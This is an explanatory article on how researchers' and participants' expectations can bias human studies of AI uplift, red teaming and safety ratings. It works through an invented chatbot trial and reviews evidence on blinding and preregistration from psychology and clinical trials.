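# Experimenter Expectancy and Blinding in Human Studies of AI Safety and Uplift

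## How expectations enter a study, and what blinding and preregistration do

An expectancy effect is a change in a study's result caused by what a researcher or participant expects to happen. It can occur without any cheating. A researcher who believes in a treatment may explain it more warmly to the people who get it, and a participant who believes in it may try harder. Medicine and psychology have long defended against these effects with blinding, which keeps people in the study from knowing who received which treatment, and preregistration, which puts the study's plan on public record before anyone sees the data. AI safety research needs both because part of its evidence now comes from people: volunteers who attempt a task with or without an AI system, testers who try to make a model misbehave, and raters who judge whether its answers are safe.

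### An invented trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new chatbot helps biology students plan how to purify a harmless protein in the lab. They advertise the study with the question "Can AI make you a better scientist?", and 200 students sign up. A computer randomly assigns 100 students to work with the chatbot and the web, and the other 100 to work with the web alone. Trialists call each group an arm, and the one without the chatbot is the control arm. Each student has four hours to write a plan.

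The students can guess from the advertisement what the group hopes to find. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Students with the chatbot feel they ought to do well, and they use all four hours. Several students in the control arm, who had signed up to try the AI, lose interest and hand in thin plans. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for studies of this type, lists this discouragement as "resentful demoralization". It also lists the opposite, "compensatory rivalry", in which people without AI work harder to prove they can keep up.

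The two research assistants who run the sessions have a good opinion of the chatbot. They give its users a longer introduction and check on them more often, and once or twice they let slip a hint while encouraging a user.

Two biologists then score the plans from 0 to 100. The file names show which study arm each plan came from. A biologist who expects AI to help reads an ambiguous step generously if a chatbot user wrote it.

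Finally, the statistician must choose between two reasonable measures, the mark for the whole plan and the mark for its critical steps, because nobody chose one beforehand. She computes both, finds a larger gap on one, and then sees good reasons to prefer it. The group publishes an average of 58 points with the chatbot and 46 without it, and reports an uplift of 12 points. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance caused by access to an AI system, but access to the chatbot caused only some of this 12-point difference.

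### The measured difference as a sum

The published number has five parts:

D = U + E + S + G + A

D is the measured difference between the arms, and U is the effect of AI access. The other letters stand for the bias that enters through the participants' effort (E), the staff's treatment of participants (S), the grading (G) and the analyst's choices (A). Because the trial is invented, we can assign its true values: 12 = 5 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 1. Expectation accounts for 7 of the 12, more than half of the reported uplift. Readers of a real paper would see only the total, not how much of it comes from each source.

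We can define the terms exactly by imagining the trial repeated many times under each of five sets of conditions. In the first, nobody reacts to the arms and the analyst has no choices to make, so the average difference is U. In the second, participants react to their arm, and the resulting change in the difference is E. The third adds the staff's reactions, the fourth adds the graders', and the fifth adds the analyst's freedom to make choices, with each change giving one more term. The terms must add up to D, but the order of the steps can change the size of each term. For example, a hint may help a student more if the student is already trying hard.

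Randomization gives the arms the same prospects on average before the treatment starts, even on characteristics that nobody measured, as Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*. It does not stop expectations from affecting effort, coaching, grading and analysis, which all come later. A bigger sample does not remove bias from effort, coaching or grading either. With 2,000 students, the group's estimate would be more precise but still biased.

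The analysis term behaves differently. It arises from chance variation, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the statistician's two measures have the same true difference, each estimated with a standard error of 3 points, and their errors are normal with correlation r. Reporting the larger difference then adds 3 × √((1 − r)/π) points on average, which is 1 point when r is 0.65. With ten times as many students, the standard error falls to about 0.95 points and the addition to about 0.3.

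Any of the four bias terms can be negative. Rivalry in the control arm shrinks the measured difference, and so does a grader who thinks that chatbots produce shallow work. A finding of no uplift in an unblinded trial is therefore not necessarily reassuring. Whether E counts as bias depends on the question. It does if the question is what the chatbot itself contributes, but it may count as part of the result if the question is how people perform with a tool they believe in. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as central to reading such trials.

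Higgins and colleagues' chapter for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, uses five domains of bias. Three of them correspond roughly to the four places in the sum. The other two are missing data and faults in the randomization. Expectations can also lead to missing data. If the weakest control students quit in disappointment, the remaining control arm is stronger and the measured uplift falls. (*Principles and Guidelines* gives the same example but reverses the direction of the effect, which is a mistake.) This dropout belongs under E in the sum because it begins with a participant's reaction to the arm.

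### What each safeguard can reduce

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people in the trial whom it might influence. It credits the method to Benjamin Franklin, as is usual. Franklin exposed mesmerism, an eighteenth-century healing technique, as a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it.

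In the chatbot trial, each role must be blinded separately. Blinding the participants would reduce E, but it requires a control condition that students cannot distinguish from the real chatbot. The control could be a sham AI that appears to help but doesn't, or an active comparator such as a weaker model. Students who talk to a chatbot for four hours usually know that they have one. Blinding the session staff would reduce S, but only until a staff member sees a student's screen.

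Blinding the graders reduces G and is much easier. Someone removes the file names, shuffles the plans and gives them to biologists who have no other part in the study. Hopewell and colleagues recommend this step even when participants and staff have to know who is in which arm. It matters most when grading requires judgement and least when the outcome is unambiguous, such as death, although medical researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. Blinding the analyst reduces A. The statistician works with arms labelled X and Y until she has made every decision about the analysis.

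Blinding people in one role does not remove bias that enters through another. If expectations lead participants in one arm to work two hours longer, a grader who does not know which arm a plan came from will still, correctly, give their plans higher marks.

People often confuse blinding with allocation concealment, which means keeping the next assignment hidden until a participant has enrolled. An assistant who knows that the next place is in the chatbot arm might save it for a promising student. Higgins and colleagues describe how trial staff have learned assignments early, for instance by holding envelopes up to a bright light. Staff can also work them out. If assignments come in blocks of four, two to each arm, anyone who has seen three of them knows the fourth. Concealment reduces none of the four bias terms, but it protects the sum's assumption that the arms began alike. Without it,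 the sum would need another term for differences at the start. Concealment is always possible, unlike blinding, so there is no good reason for an uplift trial to omit it.

Preregistration acts mainly on A. It is a public record of hypotheses, outcomes and analyses that researchers make before they see the data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the record needs a timestamp, and any change to it must leave a trace, so that readers can tell whether each decision came before or after the data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* adds that researchers have to report all the analyses they planned. If the group had named one measure in advance and kept to it, the statistician could not have picked the larger gap.

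The analysis plan is the more detailed document. It specifies the exact statistical tests, the rules for excluding participants and the treatment of missing data. Researchers fix it before the analysts learn who was in which arm. Hopewell and colleagues want a trial's steering committee to approve the protocol before the first assignment, and the full analysis plan before the dataset closes for analysis. The later deadline is harmless if nobody has seen results by arm. It protects less in an open trial, because staff who watched the sessions may already have a fair idea of which analysis choices would favour the chatbot.

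Neither document affects E or S, so a trial with an excellent preregistration can still measure the wrong thing. Preregistration can reduce G a little if it fixes the marking criteria, but a biased grader can apply a fixed rubric generously.

### Why "double-blind" is ambiguous

Since each role has its own term, a reader needs to know which roles were blind, and the phrase "double-blind" does not specify them. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, report a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of people they thought the phrase covered. They count 11 groups that a trial might blind, from participants to manuscript writers, which makes 55 possible pairs. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of researchers from 200 "double-blind" trials, which found that the trials had blinded 18 different combinations of people and that about one in five had left participants, care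 providers or data collectors unblinded.

The invented trial's result depends on which people "double-blind" refers to. If the blinding works perfectly, the result is 9 points when the graders and the statistician are blinded and 8 points when the participants and the session staff are, and the two results contain different errors.

CONSORT is the main reporting standard for randomized trials in medicine. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, its 2010 version already told authors to abandon the phrase. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaced that version with a 30-item checklist, which includes two items on blinding. Item 20a covers "Who was blinded after assignment to interventions", with participants, care providers, outcome assessors and data analysts as examples. An outcome assessor is the person or instrument that decides how well a participant did,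 here the two biologists. Item 20b covers "how blinding was achieved" and how similar the treatments were.

An adequate answer for a better-run version of the chatbot trial might be that participants and session staff knew the arm, but graders did not, because an assistant with no other role removed names and shuffled the plans. It might add that the statistician saw only coded arms until she had completed the primary analysis. Lang and Stroup also want authors to report, in a standard table, whether each blind held. An entirely unblinded trial can comply with these reporting rules by saying that it was unblinded. *Principles and Guidelines* applies the same requirement to AI trials and asks researchers to say explicitly when blinding was impossible.

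### The studies at issue

An uplift trial compares people who have AI access with people who do not, usually after random assignment. Paskov and colleagues describe growing use of such trials in decisions about deployment, governance and safety. If a trial finds that a model substantially helps novices towards a biological weapon, the model's developer may delay release or add safeguards. An employer can use the same design to test whether an AI tool makes programmers faster. The word "uplift" implies improvement, although the measured effect can be zero or negative. A consent form that invites people to an "uplift study" is therefore a demand characteristic, a cue that suggests to participants what result the researchers expect.

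In red teaming, people test a model by trying to make it behave harmfully. Developers use the findings to decide what to fix before release and whether their safeguards are good enough. Paskov and colleagues note that red teaming often lacks the controlled structure that a reliable causal estimate needs. There is often no control arm, so there may be no D to break into parts. Expectation can still enter through how long a tester persists, what the organisers tell testers to look for, who decides that an answer counts as harmful, and how the analyst counts the successes.

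In a human safety rating, people read a model's answers and judge whether each is harmful or acceptable, or which of two is safer. Developers use these judgements to compare models, train them and check automated graders. The rater is both participant and outcome assessor, which makes E and G hard to separate. Blinding here means hiding which model, or which company's model, produced the answer.

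### Expectancy, fraud and conflict of interest

Fraud means knowingly inventing or falsifying data, whereas everyone in the hypothetical trial acted in good faith, and the statistician could honestly defend her choice of measure. Fraud and expectancy effects therefore need different remedies. Blinding works well on honest people because they cannot favour an arm they cannot identify. Someone willing to make up scores can do so even when blinded, and detecting that requires access to the raw data.

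A researcher can have a conflict of interest without expecting any particular result. Hopewell and colleagues define a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement, and they stress that it does not indicate wrongdoing. They cite a study of 190 medical trials in which the odds of a positive result were about three times as high where authors had financial ties. That association does not establish the mechanism. Money may sway judgement, but companies may also seek out researchers who already believe in the product, in which case expectancy would explain part of the association.

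Interests in AI research can favor either a large or a small effect. A developer gains from a large difference in a trial of programmers' productivity and from a small one in a trial of weapons planning. A researcher who has warned in public about AI-assisted weapons may have a reputation that depends on a large difference in the weapons trial. Hopewell and colleagues count advocacy positions among non-financial conflicts, but note that people still debate where such a conflict ends and a reasonable point of view begins. Disclosing an interest informs readers but does not change the four bias terms. Blinding prevents a grader from acting on either a stake in the result or a belief about it.

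## Experiments on researchers who pass on what they expect

In the invented trial, two assistants who thought well of the chatbot added 3 points to the measured difference. Psychologists have tested whether beliefs like theirs change results. They recruit people to run a study, randomly assign what each person is told to expect, and compare the results they get. Because the assignment is random, a consistent gap between the groups has to come from the belief.

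### Photographs and rats

Robert Rosenthal, the American psychologist most closely associated with this work, began with an experiment he ran with Kermit Fode. Student assistants showed people photographs of 20 faces and asked them to rate each one from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Earlier raters had given the photographs an average rating of zero. Holtz (2021) recounts in *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* that Rosenthal and Fode told some assistants to expect an average of +5 and others −5, and presented the task as a repeat of a well-established finding. The ratings leaned towards the average each assistant had been told to expect. All the assistants read out the same instructions, so the wording can't explain the difference.

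People who rate photographs may guess what an assistant wants and oblige, but rats are unlikely to. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment in which 12 psychology students each taught five rats of the same strain to run a maze. Six students believed their rats had been bred for brightness in mazes, and six believed theirs were dull. The "bright" rats did better from the start, and some of the "dull" ones would not leave the starting position. Rosenthal later got the same result with Reed Lawson at Ohio State University, using Skinner boxes, chambers in which an animal learns to work a device for food.

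Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, report no evidence of falsified records in either study. They conclude that the expectation changed how the rats performed, not how the students judged the performance. Rosenthal is judging his own work, and the maze experiment was small. The unit of analysis is the student rather than the rat, and with only six students on each side, a couple of gifted handlers could have shifted the result considerably.

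### The classroom study

If expectations can make rats learn faster, they might do the same for children. In May 1964 the teachers at an elementary school in South San Francisco gave their pupils a standard intelligence test with a specially printed cover, believing it was a new test for predicting intellectual "blooming". Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, the school's principal, then used a table of random numbers to pick about a fifth of the children, roughly five per class. Their only intervention was to give the names to the children's new teachers in September, as an aside at the end of a staff meeting, and say that these pupils would probably make unusual gains.

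Eight months later all the pupils took the test again. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) reports that the named children had gained nearly 4 more IQ points than their classmates, and 7 more on the reasoning part. The result depended on large gains in the first two grades.

The psychologist Robert Thorndike attacked the study at once. Very young children's scores on a paper test depend on how willing they are to try the questions, and the younger pupils' first scores had been suspiciously low and erratic. The teachers had also given the later tests themselves, so they could have coached their favourites. Pellegrini and Hicks tested the coaching theory in 1972. They measured the effect as d, the gap between two groups divided by the spread of scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect was 0.85 when the testers knew which children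 were supposed to bloom, but only 0.19 when they were blind, which chance could easily produce. Coaching may well explain that study, but it doesn't explain the wider literature, because Raudenbush found no general difference between experiments with blind testers and those with informed ones.

Raudenbush collected 18 experiments on whether teachers' expectations affect pupils' IQ and asked why their results disagreed. The average effect was only 0.11, less than 2 IQ points. The best explanation for the disagreement was how long the teachers had known the pupils when the researchers gave them the false predictions. The correlation between weeks of contact and size of effect was −0.55. The effects he lists average 0.29 in the seven experiments where teachers had known the pupils for a week or less, and almost exactly zero in the other eleven.

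Teachers probably don't believe a stranger's prediction about a child they already know. This is a better explanation than expectations losing their force once people know each other. In one of the eleven experiments, the teachers heard the predictions after about 19 weeks with the class, and 61% of them said afterwards that the test information had not led them to expect the children to improve. An experiment in which most teachers say they didn't form the expectation can't show what effect it would have had.

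Even the 0.29 may be too high, because larger studies tended to find smaller effects. When Raudenbush weighted the experiments by size, the combined result was no longer statistically significant. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a later review of the dispute, concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur but are generally "small, fragile, and fleeting", and that the claim about IQ is weakly established at best.

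### The 345 studies and the critics

Most expectancy experiments measured something other than IQ, which is hard to change. Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, summarised the first 345 expectancy experiments, divided into eight areas of research. In the median area, 39% of the results were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance if expectations had no effect. The median effect was 0.70, but effects differed widely between areas. Rosnow and Rosenthal's book gives 0.14 for laboratory interviews, 0.17 for reaction times, 0.54 for learning and ability, 1.05 for judgements of physical stimuli and 1.73 for animal learning.

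Researchers are less likely to publish studies that find nothing, so a summary of this type can mislead. Rosenthal calculated that it would take more than 65,000 unreported studies with null results to bring the combined evidence down to the edge of significance. Unreported null results are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the published studies could still overstate its size. The median effect was 0.38 in doctoral dissertations, which are harder to withhold, and 0.82 in all the other studies. In studies with specific controls against cheating and recording errors, it was 0.48. A cautious reader would start from an estimate of about 0.4 rather than 0.7.

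The calculation also takes each study's statistics at face value, although Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver had already argued in 1968 that much of the evidence rested on weak analyses. Their objection is serious because researchers who choose among several comparisons, as the statistician in the invented trial did, can get many significant results from little real effect, and no count of hidden studies corrects for that. Barber also tried to repeat the photograph study and failed, as did several other groups. In the title of a 1969 paper, he was still complaining about "post-mortem analyses". Rosenthal replied, in Holtz's account, that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, and that all the results together still suggested an effect. He was right about the statistics, although the combined results probably suggested a smaller effect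 than he had first reported.

Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups repeat the photograph study and found no sign of an expectancy effect. Chow also objects that Rosenthal's student assistants were not really experimenters. This objection has some merit, because each assistant expected a single number and had no other condition to compare it with, whereas someone who runs a trial sees both arms and may have an opinion about which should do better.

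### Experimenters who saw both conditions

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, came closer to that situation. They repeated a famous experiment on priming, the idea that exposure to certain words can change people's later behaviour without their noticing. In the original experiment, John Bargh and two colleagues reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. Doyen and colleagues timed 120 students with hidden infrared sensors and sealed the word lists in envelopes so that the four experimenters could not tell who had which version. The primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, a difference well within chance.

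The group then recruited ten new experimenters and spent an hour with each, persuading five that primed people would walk more slowly and five that they would walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. Each experimenter then tested five real participants, following a strict script but knowing which of them had seen the old-age words. The experimenters timed the walk with a stopwatch because Doyen and colleagues had told them that the sensors were unreliable, although the sensors were still running.

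| Experimenters expected primed people to walk | Timed by | Primed (seconds) | Not primed (seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More slowly | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 | +0.43 |
| More slowly | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 | +0.52 |
| Faster | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 | +0.06 |
| Faster | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 | −0.63 |

When the experimenters expected primed participants to walk more slowly, the participants actually did. When the experimenters expected them to walk faster, the sensors found no notable difference, but the experimenters' stopwatch times showed the primed participants ahead by 0.63 seconds, a gap that came entirely from how the experimenters worked the stopwatches. In the invented trial's sum, the staff's influence (S) can appear in the sensor times, while the error added by the stopwatch timing counts as biased grading (G).

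Doyen and colleagues think that the old-age words and the expectation have to work together, since an expectation of speed made nobody walk faster. Their design can't settle this, because the experimenters always knew the true condition, so anyone they believed to be primed was in fact primed. The table also shows that even participants who had not seen the words took about half a second longer with the experimenters who expected slowness. The expectation may have affected everyone, or those five experimenters may have had a slower manner, and ten experimenters are too few to tell which.

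Bargh's defence was that his experimenters had been blind, as Klein (2012), writing with Doyen and others, acknowledges. If so, their expectations can't explain the 1996 result. But the result has not held up well. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which preregistered priming studies showed an average effect of 0.02. This doesn't weaken the stopwatch finding. But Replication Index also faults Bargh for building so much on two samples of 30, and the stopwatch experiment, with 50 participants, deserves some of the same suspicion.

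*The role of experimenter belief in social priming* (Gilder and Heerey, 2018) separated the effect of the experimenter's belief from the effect of the primes, which were meant to make people feel powerful or powerless. In four experiments, the experimenter entered each participant's condition into a computer, and half the time the computer secretly assigned the opposite one. Participants' behaviour followed what the experimenter believed rather than the prime they had received, on four different tasks that included a test of risk-taking and a choice between abstract and concrete descriptions of an action. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results*, participants also tended to rate the experimenter as friendlier, more attractive and more trustworthy when the experimenter thought the participant was in the high-power condition.

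*Experimenter Belief Significantly Influences Participant Behavior after a Short Pre-Experiment Interaction* (Heerey and Gilder, 2017) reports that experimenters' beliefs influenced participants' behaviour after a brief, scripted exchange at the start of a computerised experiment.

### How the belief gets into the data

The evidence is strongest for cues in tone and behaviour. In the photograph task, putting a screen between experimenter and participant halved the effect, so visual cues seem to explain only part of it. John Adair and J. S. Epstein showed that the voice can be enough. They recorded experimenters who expected high or low ratings reading out the instructions, then played the tapes to new participants with no experimenter present. The ratings shifted as much as they had in person. This is the cleanest test of the mechanism, because the recorded experimenters had no chance to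 give participants extra help, write down a wrong number or repeat a session that went badly. Gilder and Heerey's participants evidently noticed something in the experimenters' manner too, but we can't tell from the ratings what it was.

Unequal help is plausible, but nobody in this literature has isolated it. The students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more often and more gently, but they said so after the experiment, when they knew how well the rats had done. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe a similar pattern in classrooms, where teachers are warmer towards pupils they expect to do well, give them more feedback, teach them harder material and allow them longer to answer. Yet extra time with teachers does not seem to explain the original school result. Rosenthal and Jacobson point out that in classes where the named children gained more, their classmates also gained more. The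 named children also gained most in reasoning, whereas extra conversation with a teacher should have helped their verbal scores.

Doyen and colleagues isolated recording errors by timing every walk twice. Such errors may also have contributed to the effect in the 345 studies, since it was smaller where researchers had guarded against them, but the studies with those safeguards may have differed from the rest in other ways.

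None of these experiments isolates selective reruns, in which staff repeat a session because its result looks wrong. If a person's repeated attempts vary independently around their true level with a standard deviation of 10 points, keeping the better of two attempts adds 10/√π, or about 5.6 points, on average. If only chatbot users get a second attempt, this gain is larger than the chatbot's true effect in the invented trial. Outsiders are unlikely to notice because, as Rosnow and Rosenthal observe, nobody can dispute an observation the investigator has already discarded as a mistake.

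The critics' work lowered the estimate of the expectancy effect but did not eliminate it. People who run a study can unintentionally shift its results, sometimes by voice alone, and a script does not reliably prevent this. How much they shift the results is much less certain. An effect of 0.4 is a fair guess for the old experiments overall, but the effects on IQ were far smaller, and planning a protein purification may be more like taking an IQ test than rating photographs.

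### Where staff meet participants in an uplift trial

None of these experiments was an uplift trial, so applying their results to one is an inference. The closest match is onboarding, when a staff member welcomes participants and explains the task. Gilder and Heerey measured the effect of this kind of short opening contact. A staff member who already knows the participant's arm could show the same change of manner before the participant starts the task.

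Training in how to use the AI is a bigger problem, because usually only one arm needs it. An enthusiastic instructor gives that arm attention and encouragement as well as instruction, and perhaps tips about the task itself. Some of this arguably belongs to the treatment, since an employer who bought the tool would train people to use it. The tips do not, and researchers can't tell from the trial's results how much of the effect came from them.

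When participants ask questions later in a session, a staff member who expects the chatbot to help might treat a user's confusion as a technical fault to fix, but treat the same confusion in the control arm as part of the test. Staff might also encourage chatbot users more, and over a long task encouragement may affect who keeps going. The bias could also run the other way, if staff feel sorry for the people without AI and help them more. When a chatbot crashes, someone has to decide whether the participant may start again. The control arm has no chatbot to crash, so selective reruns are mainly a risk in the chatbot arm.

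Raudenbush's finding gives only limited reassurance about uplift trials. His teachers resisted because a stranger had told them something about a particular child that they had reason to doubt. Staff in an uplift trial know for certain who has the AI, and their expectation is about the AI, not the person. Getting to know a participant better gives them no reason to drop that expectation, and it gives them more chances to act on it. Staff who begin with no opinion may form one after watching the first few sessions. Rosnow and Rosenthal warn that early results can bias later ones in this way.

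Readers will find it hard to check any of this if AI researchers report as little about staff contact as psychologists have. Klein examined 346 experiments in two leading journals. Most of the papers on experiments not run online did not make clear whether an experimenter was present during the session.

Rosnow and Rosenthal recommend using more experimenters, partly so that their different expectations cancel out. That works only if the expectations differ. The staff of a company that built the model, or of an institute that has warned about it, may all expect similar results.

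## What blinding changed in clinical trials

Medicine has the most direct evidence on how much blinding matters, because researchers have compared the results of clinical trials with and without it. When blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients within a single trial, the unblinded assessors usually rate the treatment as more effective. Researchers have also compared blinded trials with unblinded ones, and the most detailed of these studies found almost no average difference in results.

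### Two assessors for the same patients

A Canadian trial tested two treatments for multiple sclerosis. Patients received drugs alone, drugs with weekly plasma exchange (in which a machine replaces the liquid part of the blood), or placebo medication with sham plasma exchange. At every assessment, two neurologists examined each patient, one who knew the treatment and one who did not. *The impact of blinding on the results of a ... multiple sclerosis clinical trial* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001; first published in 1994) reports that the blinded neurologists found neither treatment better than the placebo, while the unblinded neurologists saw a benefit from plasma exchange at 6, 12 and 24 months. If the trial had relied on the unblinded neurologists, it would have reported that benefit as a treatment effect.

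The patients were the same, so their effort or optimism can't explain the gap, which corresponds to the grading term (G) in the invented trial's sum. Patients who guessed their treatment correctly did no better than those who did not, so there is no sign that patients' beliefs changed the course of the disease.

One trial's result may be due to chance, and this trial showed the bias for only one of its two treatments. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, 2012) therefore searched for every trial in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They could analyse 21 trials with 4,391 patients. For each trial, they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and one from the unblinded assessments. The odds ratio is the odds of treatment failure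 in the treated arm divided by the odds in the control arm, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, an exaggeration of 36%.

For example, suppose half the control patients fail to recover. If blinded assessors find that 43% of treated patients fail to recover, unblinded assessors with the average bias would report about 32%. The exaggeration is smaller, at 22%, when expressed in risks rather than odds. The bias varied widely, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

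In the trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would typically have removed the bias. High agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that they are unbiased. The unblinded assessors were more generous in both arms, but they recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors in the treated arms and only 18% fewer in the control arms.

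Two reviews of other types of outcome used the same design and found similar results. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, report an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations for outcomes on a scale, such as a symptom score, and of 27% for the time until an event. The 27% is measured in hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events happen in each arm. These two reviews and the one on yes-or-no outcomes cover 51 trials, so about 30 measured scales or times.

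The result for scales is close to the result for yes-or-no outcomes. Multiplying a difference in standard deviations by π/√3 gives approximately the logarithm of an odds ratio, so 0.23 standard deviations corresponds to a ratio of about 0.66. In the invented trial, a standard error of 3 points implies that the students' marks had a standard deviation of about 21. An average bias of 0.23 standard deviations would therefore add nearly 5 points, more than the 2 we assigned to the graders. This is only a rough guide, because doctors judging symptoms may differ from biologists marking plans.

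Researchers have tested patient blinding in a similar way, by randomly assigning people to a blinded or an open part of the same trial. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 12 such trials, in which the lack of blinding exaggerated patient-reported benefits by 0.56 standard deviations. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, control patients who knew their assignment were also more likely to drop out than treated patients. The 0.56 estimate comes from trials of complementary medicine and relies on how patients said they felt, so it may not apply to how well people perform a task.

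*Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) reports that failing to blind patients multiplies the odds ratio for patient-reported outcomes by 0.36. This figure probably comes from the same 12 trials and only looks like stronger evidence because it is in different units, since 0.56 standard deviations converts to 0.36.

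### Blinded trials against unblinded trials

Few trials have two sets of assessors, so most research compares separate trials of the same treatment. In the best-known early example, from 1995, Kenneth Schulz and colleagues found that trials that were not double-blind exaggerated odds ratios by as much as 17%, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2015). Page and colleagues later combined several such studies and found an exaggeration of 8% overall, which chance could explain, and 23% for subjective outcomes. Because "double-blind" can refer to many combinations of people, we can't tell from these figures whose blinding mattered.

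Moustgaard and colleagues designed the MetaBLIND study to answer that question. They took 142 meta-analyses, containing 1,153 trials in total. Each meta-analysis included some trials that blinded a given role and some that did not. When the published papers were unclear, they contacted trial authors. They compared the estimated treatment effects of the two groups within each meta-analysis and averaged the differences. They were surprised to find no clear effect of blinding patients, healthcare providers or assessors.

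| Comparison | Who knew the treatment | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within trials | Assessors, mostly subjective outcomes | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | Hróbjartsson and colleagues |
| Within trials | Patients who reported their own outcomes | Probably 12 | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) | Wang and colleagues |
| Between trials | Assessors, subjective outcomes | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | Moustgaard and colleagues |
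| Between trials | Patients who reported their own outcomes | 132 | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) | Moustgaard and colleagues |

A ratio below 1 means that results without blinding were more favourable to the treatment.

### Why the two methods disagree

Chance is not a good explanation for the difference. The lower end of MetaBLIND's interval is 0.86 for assessors, well above 0.64, and 0.61 for patients, well above 0.36.

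Confounding is more plausible when comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones, which can differ in many other ways, than when comparing two assessors in the same trial, who see the same patients. Researchers in Estonia ran a blind and a non-blind trial of hormone therapy in parallel. Both trials had the same target population, but *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* suggests that the women who took part may have differed.

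Many of the other differences between blinded and unblinded trials should make blinding look more important than it is, because trials run carelessly in one respect tend to be run carelessly in others. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. But confounding can also hide bias. Suppose a treatment improves symptoms by 10 points in a tightly controlled blinded trial, but by only 7 in an open trial whose patients often skip doses. If bias adds 3 points to the open trial's result, both trials report a 10-point improvement, and comparing them reveals no bias. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for concealment, missing data and trial size, one at a time, but could not adjust for every difference between the trials.

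Misclassifying trials as blind or unblinded would also pull the ratio towards 1. Failed blinding would have the same effect, because a trial counted as blind would then contain some of the bias the comparison is meant to detect.

Both methods also use unusual samples. MetaBLIND could include a topic only if some trials had used blinding and others had not, which excludes fields where everyone uses it because they think it essential. Trials with two kinds of assessor are unusual too, and researchers may be more willing to pay for a second set when they already distrust the first. Of the 21 trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues analysed, 71% tested surgery or another procedure, and 81% had outcomes that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for subjectivity. The patient studies differ even more from MetaBLIND, where only five of the 132 trials with patient-reported outcomes tested complementary medicine.

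The paired assessments were also not perfectly matched. One assessor might be a nurse and the other a doctor, or one might inspect a wound while the other saw a photograph. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no trial free of such problems, but the problems did not clearly affect the results.

Comparisons within trials and comparisons between trials may disagree less than their best-known results suggest. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three reviews of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and found that effects were exaggerated by only 14% when assessors were not blind. It also combined 12 studies that compared separate trials and found an exaggeration of 18%, though with low confidence. MetaBLIND is therefore not typical of studies that compare separate trials. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect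 size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, which covers oral health, also found effects 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials that did not blind both patients and assessors.

The comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias a judgement, because fewer other things differ. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to deduct 36% from every unblinded result. For subjective outcomes, it seems reasonable to expect an average exaggeration between 14% and 36%, but a particular trial could fall far outside that range. Webster, Bishop and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* that the average effect can be small even if the effects in some areas, such as pain, are large. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever feasible.

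The evidence for trusting objective outcomes in unblinded trials is weaker than the usual advice implies. Bias should be smaller when an outcome requires little judgment, and the 21 trials fit that idea, with a ratio of 0.55 for highly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. But chance could explain the difference, and none of the trials had a clearly objective outcome such as death. MetaBLIND found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with estimates of 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, which was also well within chance. The case for trusting objective outcomes therefore rests more on reasoning than on these data, and that reasoning applies only to how outcomes are measured, not to changes in how patients behave because they know their treatment.

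### When the treatment reveals itself

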